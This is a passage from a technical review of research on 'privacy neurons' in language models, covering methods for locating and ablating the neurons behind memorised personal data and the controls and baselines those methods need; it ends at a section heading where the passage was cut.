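Part of the difference may come from what counts as an attention neuron. Shaaban and Elmahallawy count the entries of the attention heads' combined output, just before the layer's final projection, while Chen and colleagues instead count queries, keys and values. The value units are the fairest comparison because attention only takes weighted averages of values, so in GPT-Neo, zeroing one value unit at every position zeroes exactly one entry of the combined output. Chen and colleagues found a lower ratio for value units too, so the disagreement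 remains.

Because neuron counts alone can't show which component matters more, Shaaban and Elmahallawy also zeroed equal numbers of neurons of each type (1,000 in Llama-3.2-1B and 3,600 in Mistral-7B). They then measured how often an attacker picked the right name from 50 candidates, compared with 2% for random guessing. The perplexity figures compare each model's perplexity on unseen text after the ablation with its perplexity before.

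| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B: attacker's accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: perplexity ratio | Mistral-7B: attacker's accuracy | Mistral-7B: perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.96% | 1.00 | 49.17% | 1.00 |
| Feed-forward only | 5.65% | 1.09 | 11.63% | 0.84 |
| Attention only | 2.99% | 1.70 | 16.94% | 0.77 |
| Both, ranked together | 5.32% | 1.10 | 9.63% | 0.81 |

Targeting only attention neurons or only feed-forward neurons cut the leak by more than half, so both types contribute. When the method ranked the two types together, attention neurons made up 37% of those selected in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Mistral-7B, compared with the 20% and 22% expected from a random draw. Targeting this mix worked only slightly better than targeting feed-forward neurons alone.

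A thousand neurons are 3.1% of Llama-3.2-1B's attention neurons but only 0.8% of its feed-forward neurons. The attention-only result looks the most impressive, but removing this larger fraction raised perplexity by 70%, so some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from general damage. Estimating how much would require a random attention-only ablation of the same size, which the comparison doesn't include.

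Within a single study, the answer can also depend on the measure. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how training on a sequence changes a model's ability to reproduce it. They used the Pythia models and measured how far the update from a sequence pushes the weights in the direction that makes that same sequence more likely. This effect was strongest in feed-forward layers. But most of the individual weights they selected as most influential and set to zero were in attention. In models of up to a billion parameters, they could remove the memorised sequences by intervening on a single attention head.

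Eichin and colleagues' first ranking consisted largely of weights in the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Zeroing those weights harmed the model's performance on ordinary text as fast as it removed memorised text, so they left the embeddings out of later rankings. The high scores reflected a large training effect, but the ablation showed that they could not be used to locate memorised text specifically.

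### Early layers or late layers

The reversal between synthetic text and court records resembles an older dispute about verbatim memorisation, the exact reproduction of any training text, private or not. Some researchers find it mainly in early layers and others in late ones.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found evidence for early layers in the smallest GPT-Neo, one of the models that Chen and colleagues used. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, they compared 442 passages that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it could not. They measured how sensitive the model's error on each passage was to each weight. For memorised passages, relatively more of that sensitivity was in the lower layers. One attention head in layer 1 stood out, and it attended mostly to rare words.

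Stoehr and colleagues scored each component by its single most sensitive weight. This favours large components, since the largest of two million numbers tends to exceed the largest of fifty thousand. The head stood out even though its value matrix is far smaller than the feed-forward matrices, which makes the finding more convincing. They also fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, chosen to change memorised passages and leave others unchanged. This erased memorised passages better than fine-tuning all the weights, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work at all.

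Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, argue that memorization depends on late layers. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time in GPT-Neo and Pythia models, so that tokens in that layer could not draw on earlier tokens. In the 24-layer GPT-Neo, bypassing attention in a layer in the last quarter sharply reduced exact reproduction of training text and barely affected scores on general benchmarks. Bypassing it in early layers lowered those scores much more.

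These results conflict less than they seem to. Menta and colleagues looked for layers where memorisation can be reduced with little harm to the model's other abilities, and a layer can contribute heavily to memorisation without being one of them. Disturbing an early layer affects every later layer, so ordinary abilities suffer as well. Exact reproduction is also easy to disrupt, because one wrong token in 50 counts as a failure, while a multiple-choice answer can stay correct after a small disturbance. A late layer might therefore pass this test because it helps settle the exact wording, even if the model retrieved the passage in an earlier layer. The bypass also affects only attention, so it doesn't show what the feed-forward layers store.

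In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) propose that the two camps studied different texts. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify maps of the attention in Pythia models, and tried 54 ways of sorting the training sequences into classes. The networks best distinguished three classes: sequences the model hadn't memorised, memorised sequences whose continuation is largely predictable from the prompt ("guess"), and the remaining memorised sequences ("recall"). The networks relied on lower layers to recognise guessed sequences and on the last layers to recognise recalled ones. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the memorised passages in Stoehr and colleagues' data were computer code, which is often predictable.

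An email address would fall on both sides of this division. Given the prompt "The email address of Ruth Okafor is", a model can copy "ruth.okafor" from the prompt but has to recall the digits "4471". Neurons chosen for their effect on the whole address could then lie in both early and late layers, and the profile would depend on how much of each string the model can copy. This might help explain why Shaaban and Elmahallawy got opposite profiles from two kinds of text. However, they didn't sort their records this way, and an invented name in a synthetic record should be hard to guess.

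Predictable text can't be the whole reason for the early-layer results. Eichin and colleagues, who also used Pythia models, removed code and repetitive sequences from their sample, leaving mostly natural English, and still found that lower layers were the most involved. Their method can detect different things from that of Dentan and colleagues, who looked for attention patterns that distinguish one class of sequence from another. Eichin and colleagues followed changes to the weights and then tested some of those weights by ablation. The ablation strengthens their evidence, but they studied only 64 memorised sequences per model.

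Memorisation may also build up across layers. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks after giving 15% of the training examples wrong labels, which the models had to memorise. Replacing any one layer with its counterpart from a cleanly trained model usually reversed less than 15% of the memorised labels. On the two tasks they examined most closely, full reversal required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers mattered more overall, but later layers gained importance on tasks where the model generalised well.

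Dankers and Titov also tracked the internal representations of the mislabelled examples. These moved gradually from the correct class towards the wrong one, so replacing early layers stopped the movement before it had gone far. This alone can make early layers look like the storage place in an ablation. However, a memorised label is much simpler than a phone number, and the representations of strings may not move gradually in the same way.

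The spread over layers may also differ between model families. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, removed attention heads one at a time and measured the effect on memorised text. Models of different sizes in the same family had similar profiles over layers, with an average similarity close to 0.9 among the Pythia models. The profiles differed more between families, so a flat profile in GPT-Neo is poor evidence about Mistral or Llama. An engineer who wants to remove PII has no good reason to search only the early layers or only the late ones.

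### How a method can fix the profile in advance

A profile is informative only if the method could have produced a different one. A method that takes the top 2% of neurons in every layer will select 61 feed-forward neurons in each layer of the smallest GPT-Neo, even if the model keeps every phone number in layer 9. The profile is flat because of the selection rule, so a researcher can't use it to learn how the model spreads personal data over layers. Likewise, a researcher can't compare components if the method takes a fixed percentage of neurons from each one or, like DEPN, selects only feed-forward neurons.

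Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shaaban and Elmahallawy set such quotas, so their profiles could have come out differently. But a single ranking of the whole model needs scores that are comparable across layers. If neurons in one layer have much larger activations, a score that multiplies by activation will rank them higher regardless of what the layer stores. Shaaban and Elmahallawy reduced this problem by dividing each neuron's score by the total size of its contributions with and without PII.

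Running the same selection on ordinary text is a useful check. If recipes and contract clauses give the same profile as phone numbers, the profile probably comes from the method or the general layout of the model. Eichin and colleagues made a similar comparison with sequences the model had not memorised, and found that the training signal in feed-forward layers was about half as strong.

### Why location cannot show specificity

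Even a profile found only with PII would not show that the neurons are specific to PII, because it gives only their positions, and specificity depends on what else the neurons do. Twenty neurons in one late layer might all help to write the @ sign in any text, while twenty scattered across the whole model might do nothing except produce Ruth Okafor's address.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy's random control removed the same number of neurons as their method did from the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, so the two sets were distributed identically over layers and components. In Mistral-7B on synthetic text, removing the selected neurons cut the attacker's accuracy from 49.17% to 6.64%, while removing the random ones cut it only to 29.57%. Their distribution therefore can't explain why the selected neurons mattered more for PII.

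Chen and colleagues found that different categories of PII had similar profiles too, but this doesn't mean that the categories shared neurons. The neurons for Ruth Okafor's address and those for Tom Brandt's could each include 61 from every feed-forward layer and share all or none of them.

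## Comparing the neuron sets of different kinds of text

A researcher can test whether two kinds of text depend on the same neurons by selecting a set of neurons for each and counting how many appear in both. Chen and colleagues did this for several kinds of PII, and their claim of "PII specificity" is based on the result. The count is hard to interpret because two unrelated sets usually share some neurons by chance, and two sets selected for the same kind of text rarely match completely.

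### The test on court records

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo on a full collection of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used a tagging program to mark persons, laws, dates and geopolitical entities, such as countries and cities, and found a separate set of neurons for each category. For comparison, they added a set for a second subset of dates, which they call DATE*, and a set for RANDOM text, which could be any information in the corpus. They calculated an "overlapping ratio" for each pair of sets and plotted the ratios as a heatmap.

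The overlap between the two date sets was "very high". Sets for different categories overlapped less, and the RANDOM set was even more distinct. Chen and colleagues give no numbers for these results in their text and no formula for the overlap ratio, so "very high" could mean 60% or 95%, and the gap between categories could be large or small.

The test bears mainly on category specificity, and its result counts somewhat against record specificity. The two date samples are different subsets, so if the neurons encoded individual dates, the two neuron sets should share few neurons except those for dates that occur in both samples. A very high overlap suggests that the neurons help the model write dates in general. Neurons for single dates might still exist but go undetected, because pooling many dates tends to exclude them.

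### Two measures of overlap

Researchers usually report one of two ratios. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either set. The overlap coefficient divides it by the size of the smaller set:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad C(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

If two sets of equal size share half their neurons, the overlap coefficient is 0.50 but the Jaccard index is only 0.33.

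The two measures differ more when the sets have different sizes. Suppose a method selects 1,000 neurons for dates and 4,000 for names, and all the date neurons are also name neurons. The overlap coefficient is 1, while the Jaccard index is 0.25. Chen and colleagues' method doesn't fix the size of a set in advance, so the sets for different categories may well differ in size. If their ratio is the Jaccard index, size differences alone would lower the measured overlap between categories. The two date sets are probably similar in size, so their overlap would not fall for this reason.

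The result can also depend on which parts of the model researchers compare. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads and connections behind leaks of names, locations and "race", a category that includes nationality and religion. They used the same European court records and six models. Between categories, the Jaccard index was 54% to 96% for heads but only 23% to 50% for the connections between them. They conclude that different kinds of PII have distinct pathways through largely shared heads.

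Even the high figures for heads are hard to interpret without knowing how many heads each set contains. Two random sets that each contained 90% of a model's heads would have a Jaccard index of about 0.82. Hughes and colleagues also compare only different categories, so they report no Jaccard index for two samples of names to compare with the other figures.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

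If a researcher draws $K_A$ and $K_B$ neurons at random from the same $N$, the two sets will share on average

$$\text{chance overlap} = \frac{K_A K_B}{N}$$

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and each set contains 3,500 of them, or 3.5%, the largest share in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Two random sets would share about 122 neurons, with a standard deviation of about 11. An overlap of 200 would be far above chance.

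But if the method selects only feed-forward neurons, and the model has 50,000 of them, two random sets of the same sizes would share about 245 neurons. The observed overlap of 200 would then be below chance, although neither set has changed.

The baseline must therefore match the way each set is distributed over layers and components. If the sets contain $a_c$ and $b_c$ neurons from part $c$ of the model, such as the feed-forward neurons of layer 5, and that part has $N_c$ neurons in all, then

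$$\text{matched chance overlap} = \sum_c \frac{a_c b_c}{N_c}$$

This correction is fairly small for a set like Chen and colleagues', whose neurons are spread almost evenly over the layers. The smallest GPT-Neo has 64,512 query, key, value and feed-forward units. Two random sets of 2% of these units, or 1,290 neurons each, would share about 26. If every selected neuron were in a feed-forward layer, and the layers contributed equally, the two sets would share about 45 neurons, or 3.5% of each set. A preference for certain components could therefore not produce a very high overlap by itself.

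Matching random sets by layer can also lower the baseline overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shaaban and Elmahallawy found more of the selected neurons in early layers for synthetic text and more in late layers for court records. Two random sets split between the halves of the model in those proportions would have about 127 neurons in common, compared with 151 if layers are ignored. A low overlap between two kinds of text can therefore come partly from a difference in layers.

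When a selection rule is too complicated for a formula to give the chance overlap, a researcher can estimate it by simulation. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) estimates its chance overlap from 100,000 random draws. The study used one part of the data to choose the neuron set size that maximised the Jaccard index, and another part to measure the overlap. Using the same data for both would have inflated the result.

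An overlap can be far above chance and still be small. For each of several language models, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected a set of neurons that help distinguish that model's output from human writing. The average Jaccard index between sets was 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected by chance. The sets for MPT and GPT-2 shared 12 neurons, where chance would give less than one, but most of the neurons in each set were absent from the other. A heatmap of these overlaps therefore needs the chance level printed beside it.

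A matched baseline still treats all the neurons in one part of a layer as interchangeable, but a neuron that helps with grammar in all kinds of text is likely to appear in many sets. Two categories can therefore overlap well above chance without sharing anything related to privacy. The RANDOM set could help detect such neurons if it were a good comparison.

### How well two sets for the same text agree

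Low overlap between the neuron sets for names and dates is weak evidence of specificity if two sets selected separately for names would overlap just as little. This could happen if the selection is unstable, so that a small change in the data or in the random numbers used for training gives a different set.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy found considerable instability in their method. In Gemma-2-2B, they selected the same number of neurons using 50 leaked records and then using 100 that included the first 50, but the two sets shared only about half their neurons. This is still far above chance, since two random sets of 4,686 neurons would share about 75, and half is more than 2,300. But it means that, at least with this method, a 50% overlap between two categories would not be evidence that the categories use different neurons.

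The same experiment shows that unstable sets can still be useful, since removing either set reduced the name leak by a similar amount. An attacker guessed 40.86% of names correctly before removal, 10.30% after removal of the 50-record set, and 8.64% after removal of the 100-record set. Many different sets may therefore work, and the method finds one of them.

Learned masks can have the same problem. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) used a method much like Chen and colleagues' to find the parts of GPT-2 responsible for small groups of facts, such as "A house is a building". Some of their masks removed individual weights (the connections between neurons) and others removed whole neurons.

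Three weight masks trained on the same facts with different random seeds had, on average, 3.7% of their combined weights in common. Masks for three different groups of facts, trained with the same seed, had 3.56% in common. Since masks for the same facts overlapped almost as little as masks for different facts, the second comparison alone doesn't show that GPT-2 stores the three groups of facts in separate places.

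A chance baseline would not have exposed this, because three random masks of that size would share only about 0.005% of their combined weights, and both figures are hundreds of times higher. The overlap may exceed chance partly because the masks concentrated in similar layers and attention heads. The weights common to all three seeds also seem to have mattered little, since removing them alone barely suppressed the facts.

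Chen and colleagues mask neurons. Bayazit and colleagues' neuron masks were more stable, with 34% to 44% in common across seeds, but Bayazit and colleagues give no matching figure for neuron masks of different facts. If Chen and colleagues' masks were about as stable, a 40% overlap between persons and laws could be just the overlap expected between any two runs.

The second date sample partly answers this objection, because the two date sets would not have overlapped so strongly if the selection had been highly unstable. However, Chen and colleagues report a second sample only for dates, which are probably the easiest category to reproduce. There are only twelve months, and most years in court cases fall within a few decades. Names vary much more, so two samples of names may agree less.

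The following invented numbers show why this matters. Each set contains 3,500 neurons:

| Sets compared | Neurons shared in model 1 | Neurons shared in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and other dates | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Dates and names | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Names and other names | 2,800 | 1,200 |

In model 1, names and dates clearly have different neuron sets. In model 2, the sets from two samples of names are no more alike than the sets for names and dates, so either the method is unstable for names or different names depend on different neurons. Chen and colleagues' heatmap, as they describe it, is compatible with both models because it has no equivalent of the last row.

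Larger samples can make the selected set of neurons more stable. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in two language models, using samples of a thousand to a hundred million tokens. As the samples grew, the selected set changed less from one size to the next. The study settled on ten million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation. Chen and colleagues could plot a similar comparison for each category. The categories may well differ in how much data they offer. Hughes and colleagues counted 63,685 names but only 2,089 locations in the court records, although they selected 1,000 passages of each to find the responsible parts of the model.

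The cutoff can also affect the overlap. Neurons just above it often score almost the same as those just below, so a small change in the data can swap many of them. If only these borderline neurons are unstable, the overlap between two date sets should rise as a researcher keeps only the higher-scoring neurons. A researcher needs to compare at least two cutoffs to tell this apart from instability among the top neurons. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's experiment, the overlap was about half whether they kept 1.6% or 3.2% of the neurons, so the borderline neurons may not explain all of the disagreement.

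A researcher can also check whether the pattern recurs in another model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks, then measures whether the pairs that overlap most in one model also overlap most in the others. Chen and colleagues could compare the heatmaps from their two sizes of GPT-Neo in the same way. If the neurons for laws overlapped more with those for dates than with those for persons in both models, instability would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

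### Entity types, stock phrases and random text

Even if repeated runs confirmed the heatmap, it would still be unclear whether the differences have anything to do with privacy. Of the four categories, only persons are personal data in the ordinary sense. A law such as "Article 6 of the Convention" is public and appears in many cases. A date or a country can help to identify someone, but usually only in combination with other details. The heatmap might only show that a model uses different neurons to write dates, laws and names, which it would also do when writing encyclopedia text.

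The neurons the mask selects might also have little to do with memorisation. The mask learns to lower the probability of every tagged item, whether or not the model has memorised it. Before any masking, the larger GPT-Neo correctly predicted 63.3% of the PII tokens in the court records, and some of those would have been easy guesses. After "13 April", a model reading a case from the 1990s can guess "19" without remembering anything about the case. The date neurons could therefore be mostly neurons for months and digits.

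The surrounding text could also cause overlap. Court records repeat stock phrases, and dates tend to appear in the same ones. One passage printed by Chen and colleagues begins "Between 2 April and 13 April 1999 the investigator questioned", and many other cases will contain something similar. Switching off neurons that respond to "Between" or "investigator" might make the date less likely. Those neurons would then appear in the sets for both date samples, even if they had no role in producing dates elsewhere.

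To separate the effect of a date from that of the phrases around it, a researcher could compare the neurons selected for dates in court records with those selected for dates in emails, using the same model for both. The researcher could also shuffle the words before each date. If the selected neurons then changed completely, that would suggest that the original set depended heavily on stock phrases. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) used a similar test for languages, selecting neurons first from normal text and then from the same text with its words shuffled. The overlap stayed high, so the selection depended little on word order.

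Translation changes the phrases but keeps the private facts. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* fine-tuned models on English texts about people's jobs, phone numbers and email addresses, then asked about the same people in six languages. Neurons selected in all six languages can't depend on a single English phrase. However, the paper didn't also select neurons for non-private questions as a comparison, so the shared neurons could be ones that help the models answer questions about anything.

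The RANDOM set should show which neurons are used for ordinary text, but it differs from the PII sets in too many ways. Dates contain digits and names have capital letters, while a random passage may have neither. It may also come from a different part of the case, with a different topic and style. If the date and name sets share more neurons with each other than with RANDOM, this could be because both are short, specific items that often appear in descriptions of events. Names of ships or newspapers would be a better comparison for names of people.

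The training method makes RANDOM even harder to interpret. When the target is ordinary text, the updates that suppress the target and those that protect ordinary text point in nearly opposite directions. The resulting set may depend heavily on random variation and the order of training. In that case it would differ from every other set, including a second RANDOM set. Chen and colleagues don't report a second RANDOM set, so the low overlap between RANDOM and PII could be a product of the method.

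### Matched text and other missing controls

Most of these explanations could be tested by adding a few sets to the heatmap:

| Sets to compare | What a high overlap would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same names with different random seeds | The method is stable for names |
| Names and other names | Different people's names depend on many of the same neurons |
| Random text and other random text | The RANDOM set is stable enough to use as a comparison |
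| Dates in court records and dates in emails | The neurons serve dates, whatever phrases surround them |
| Real names and invented names in the same sentences | The neurons help write names, whether or not the model has memorised them |
| Dates in training cases and dates in unseen cases | The neurons do not depend on memorisation of the cases |

Invented values are useful because they can remove the personal fact while keeping the sentence and the format. Shaaban and Elmahallawy built a generator for such values as part of their method. It replaces each digit with a random digit and turns most words into pronounceable nonsense of similar length, keeping capitals and punctuation. For example, "Parker Friesen" becomes "Luleh Adefagam". If any word of three or more letters matches a real private value in the data, the generator retries, up to 50 times.

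The nonsense value "7:66 PM", which replaces "4:56 PM", has the right format but isn't a time. Neurons that help a model write plausible times might be missing from the set found with invented text, which would make the neurons for real times look more specific than they are. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tried a standard program that produces realistic values. It turned "Parker Friesen" into "Brittney Reeves" and "4:56 PM" into "08:18:09", a valid time in a different format. Even after 50 attempts, 1,877 of its values shared a word with real private data, mostly common words such as email domains and state names. A researcher could use both kinds of invented text and see whether the result changes.

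A model will also assign most invented values a much lower probability than memorised ones, so a method may select different neurons only because it starts from a different probability. Real dates from unseen cases are a more natural comparison. They appear in the same format and with the same topics and stock phrases as the training dates, but the model can't have memorised them from those cases. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the full collection, so to make this comparison they would have to withhold some cases and fine-tune the model again.

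A check that takes less work is to repeat the whole test on GPT-Neo as it was before fine-tuning on the court records. If the heatmap looked the same, memorisation during fine-tuning could not be the cause. This check is particularly important for learned masks, which can show apparent structure even in a model that has learned nothing. *Break It Down* (2023) trained masks on a version of BERT with random weights and still obtained subnetworks that did better on their target subtask than on another. In its main overlap analysis, the study trained three masks for each of two subtasks in the same trained model. Masks for the same subtask overlapped substantially more than masks for different subtasks. Chen and colleagues would need to make the same comparison for names, laws and places.

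## Switching the neurons off and measuring what else fails

Ablation is a more direct test of whether privacy neurons are specific than measuring overlap between sets of neurons. A researcher switches off one set, measures how much worse the model performs on several kinds of text, and repeats the measurements with other sets. Overlap alone can't show whether privacy neurons are specific, because two sets can have few members in common and still both be necessary for the same text.

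### A table of losses

The results fit in a table with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each kind of text. Each cell contains a loss:

$$L(S,T) = \text{performance on text } T \text{ before ablating set } S \;-\; \text{performance on } T \text{ afterwards}$$

The following losses are invented, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Neurons ablated | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Ordinary text |
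|---|---|---|---|
| Email set | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| Phone set | 38 | 12 | 3 |
| Random set | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Ablating the email set lowers the model's score by 40 points on email addresses and 10 on phone numbers, but ablating the phone set also lowers the score on email addresses by 38 points. Performance on email addresses is easier to disrupt in this model, and a researcher who ablated only the email set might mistake this for evidence that those neurons are specific to email addresses.

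A single column can also mislead. If switching off the email set harms performance on email addresses more than switching off the phone set does, the email set may just contain more neurons, or more important ones. In a convincing table, switching off each set harms performance on its own kind of text more than on any other kind, and more than switching off any other set does. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients with brain injuries and call it a double dissociation.

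The random row shows how much damage to expect from removing any neurons. Here it accounts for half of the email set's effect on email addresses. As with the baseline for overlap, the random set should match the selected set in every layer and component. Even a matched set may be too weak a control, because many neurons are nearly inactive on any given text. A random draw will include a lot of them, so removing almost any set of active neurons would do more harm. A stricter control would also match the neurons' average activations.

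A researcher also needs several budgets. If the budget is too small, backup neurons can hide the effect, and if it is too large, everything fails. In their 2024 experiment with 22 phone numbers in GPT-2, Wu and colleagues also varied the budget and counted what happened to all 93 numbers that the model had memorised:

| Neurons zeroed | Numbers with lower exposure | Numbers with higher exposure | Average exposure | Perplexity |
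|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+ | 25 | 36 | 15.92 | 8.75 |
| 200+ | 59 | 20 | 14.26 | 9.61 |
| 400+ | 83 | 6 | 11.85 | 9.87 |
| 2,500+ | 91 | 0 | 8.18 | 16.74 |

At the smallest budget, more numbers became easier to extract than became harder. Some records can therefore become easier to extract even when the average in the cell suggests protection. Exposure also rose for 977 of the 27,357 numbers that the model had not memorised. Wu and colleagues call this the "privacy seesaw".

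### Which texts to test

Ordinary text is the usual control, but a model can pass that test and still fail on text closer to the target. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suppressed passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce. They edited the output vectors of a few feed-forward neurons instead of zeroing the neurons, which would have removed everything those neurons contribute to any text. With up to five edits per passage, accuracy on general tasks changed by less than 0.4 points. However, the damage was 19.31% in other contexts where the correct next word was one they had suppressed.

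If a researcher ablates the neurons for Ruth Okafor's email address, testing the model on recipes would miss damage to its predictions of other text that shares parts of the address. Better tests would include her colleagues' addresses, which also end in halden.example, and a catalogue with the part number 4471, which also appears in her address.

Researchers also need to test thoroughly whether the target text can still be recovered. Hakimi and colleagues recovered 14.51% of the suppressed passages when the model always chose its most probable next token, and 24.45% when they tried 21 outputs per passage, using several ways of generating text. With REVS, an older editing method, the recovery rate was lower on the first test (12.62%) but higher on the second (32.02%). A researcher who checks only the most probable output will overstate how much of the target text the model has lost, and may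 rank two methods in the wrong order.

### Zero or average activation

Most of these experiments set a neuron's activation to zero. Replacing the activation $h_i$ with any constant $c$ changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta o = (c - h_i)\,v_i$$

Zero ablation uses $c = 0$. Mean ablation sets $c$ to the neuron's average activation over some collection of text.

If a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the model reads, it carries almost no information about the text, but the later layers have adapted to its steady contribution. Zeroing it removes about $5v_i$ on every input and may harm recipes and email addresses alike, which makes the neuron look shared between them. Setting it to 5, roughly its average, changes the output by at most $0.1v_i$ and probably harms nothing. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) similarly explains that a zero can be unusual enough to act as a strong signal,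 while an average is closer to missing information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests whether parts of a model are necessary for a task and specific to it, repeated its main experiments with averages for this reason.

Neither zeroing neurons nor setting them to their averages is always more damaging. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so aggressive that more of the model had to be kept to preserve performance. But in image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing units did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. An average can be an unusual value for a neuron. For example, a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 might average 5, a value it never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) therefore also tries setting neurons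 to their most common activation.

The text used to compute the average also matters. Imagine a neuron that averages 0.2 on ordinary text, 6.0 on email addresses in general and 6.1 on Ruth Okafor's. Setting it to 0.2 removes the signal that an email address is coming, so the model may get worse at recalling her address. Setting it to 6.0 keeps that signal and removes only the small part that distinguishes her address from other people's. The second replacement is the better test of record specificity, but it only suits the email columns, because an activation of 6.0 would be very unusual in a recipe.

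Researchers can also replace an activation with its value on a neutral version of the same input, such as the same sentence with a stranger's name. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes this as partial ablation, since the neutral version may still contain useful information. Here, it would still indicate that an email address comes next.

Some evidence from GPT-2 suggests that zeroing exaggerates the damage. Wu and colleagues zeroed more than 2,500 neurons in one test and, in another, shifted a similar number of activations by fixed amounts calculated from real and dummy phone numbers. Perplexity rose to 16.74 with zeroing but only to 10.20 with shifting, which also reduced exposure further. The larger rise therefore doesn't show that the model needs all the information in those neurons to predict ordinary text. It may still need much of that information, because a shifted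 neuron's activation continues to vary with the text.

### PII and general text in GPT-Neo

Chen and colleagues filled in one row of the table for each model and dataset. They ablated the neurons selected by their learned mask and measured the loss on PII and on "general information", meaning random other text. Their main measure is memorisation accuracy, the share of tokens in a sequence $x$ that the model predicts correctly:

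$$\text{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\left\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\right\}$$

At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens and scores a point if its most probable next token is right. It can therefore miss the first digit of a phone number and still earn points for the rest, although it would have generated a wrong number on its own. This scoring can overstate leakage considerably. Hakimi and colleagues found 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B seemed to reproduce when given the true preceding tokens, but it reproduced only 634 of them when generating on its own. Part of the drop came from a stricter threshold in the second test.

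| Text and model | PII before | PII after | General text before | General text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court records, GPT-Neo 125M | 31.93% | 18.05% | 59.10% | 50.20% |
| Court records, GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.3% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| Enron emails, GPT-Neo 125M | 45.83% | 5.60% | 55.63% | 52.43% |
| Enron emails, GPT-Neo 1.3B | 52.17% | 17.70% | 67.12% | 63.24% |

Accuracy fell more on PII than on general text in all four cases. On court records, the larger model lost 43.3 points on PII and 5.3 on general text, a ratio of about eight to one. The smaller model lost 13.9 and 8.9 points, a ratio of less than two to one.

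On PII in court records, both models ended at about 20%, and the larger one lost more mainly because it started higher. On the Enron emails, the smaller model lost more on PII and less on general text. These results don't establish that larger models keep PII more separate.

Chen and colleagues say that the models' predictive ability on general information is preserved, but that depends partly on the measure. They also report extraction likelihood, which measures how much the model's own continuation of a passage overlaps with the true one. For the smaller model on the Enron emails, memorisation accuracy on general text fell by 6% of its original value, but extraction likelihood fell by 38%, from 3.21% to 2.00%. Small losses in next-token accuracy can add up over a long continuation, because each mistake affects what follows.

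#### What the budget curve says about sharing

When Chen and colleagues masked more than 2% of neurons in their test on court records, the model began to do worse on general text. Accuracy on PII did not come close to zero until they masked about 3.5%. They conclude that the larger masks include neurons entangled with other knowledge.

One reading is that GPT-Neo uses some neurons mostly for PII and others for both PII and general text. A mask covering up to 2% of neurons could consist largely of the PII neurons, but erasing the remaining PII would require masking some of the shared ones. This would be evidence that privacy neurons are partly specific to personal data.

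The curve would also have this shape if no neuron were specific to personal data. The mask's training penalises damage to the model's performance on ordinary text, so it should first choose the neurons that do the least damage when switched off, even if switching off any neuron does some. The model may also be able to lose any 2% of its neurons before this performance starts to fail, because other neurons can compensate. Switching off random sets of 1%, 2% and 3.5% of neurons would help to tell these explanations apart, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

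The results in the table are also hard to reconcile with the curve. At the compromise setting Chen and colleagues chose, the smaller model still lost 8.9 points on general text from court records. They don't say which model the curve describes, so the 2% threshold may not apply to both models.

Near-zero accuracy on PII isn't necessarily a good result, because a model can guess some PII tokens without having memorised them. For comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-Neo on court records in which a placeholder replaced the PII. It still predicted 19.50% of PII tokens correctly, which is a rough estimate of how many can be guessed. The true share may be higher, because this model had learned to write the placeholder and was also poor at predicting general text (37.73%).

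The ablated model scored 18.05% on the same PII, so it had probably lost nearly everything it had memorised and perhaps some ability to guess. Driving accuracy close to zero must also remove much of the ability to guess. The neurons in the 3.5% mask therefore can't all be value-specific. Some of them help the model write plausible names and dates, which may be one reason the model gets worse at general text.

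Chen and colleagues' other comparisons are with different ways of protecting privacy, such as unlearning. These help an engineer choose a method but don't show what happens when other neurons are switched off. The most informative missing test is to ablate the neurons for each category of personal data and measure the effect on the other categories. Chen and colleagues report only how much the categories' neurons overlap, so category specificity remains untested by ablation.

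### One memorised passage against the others

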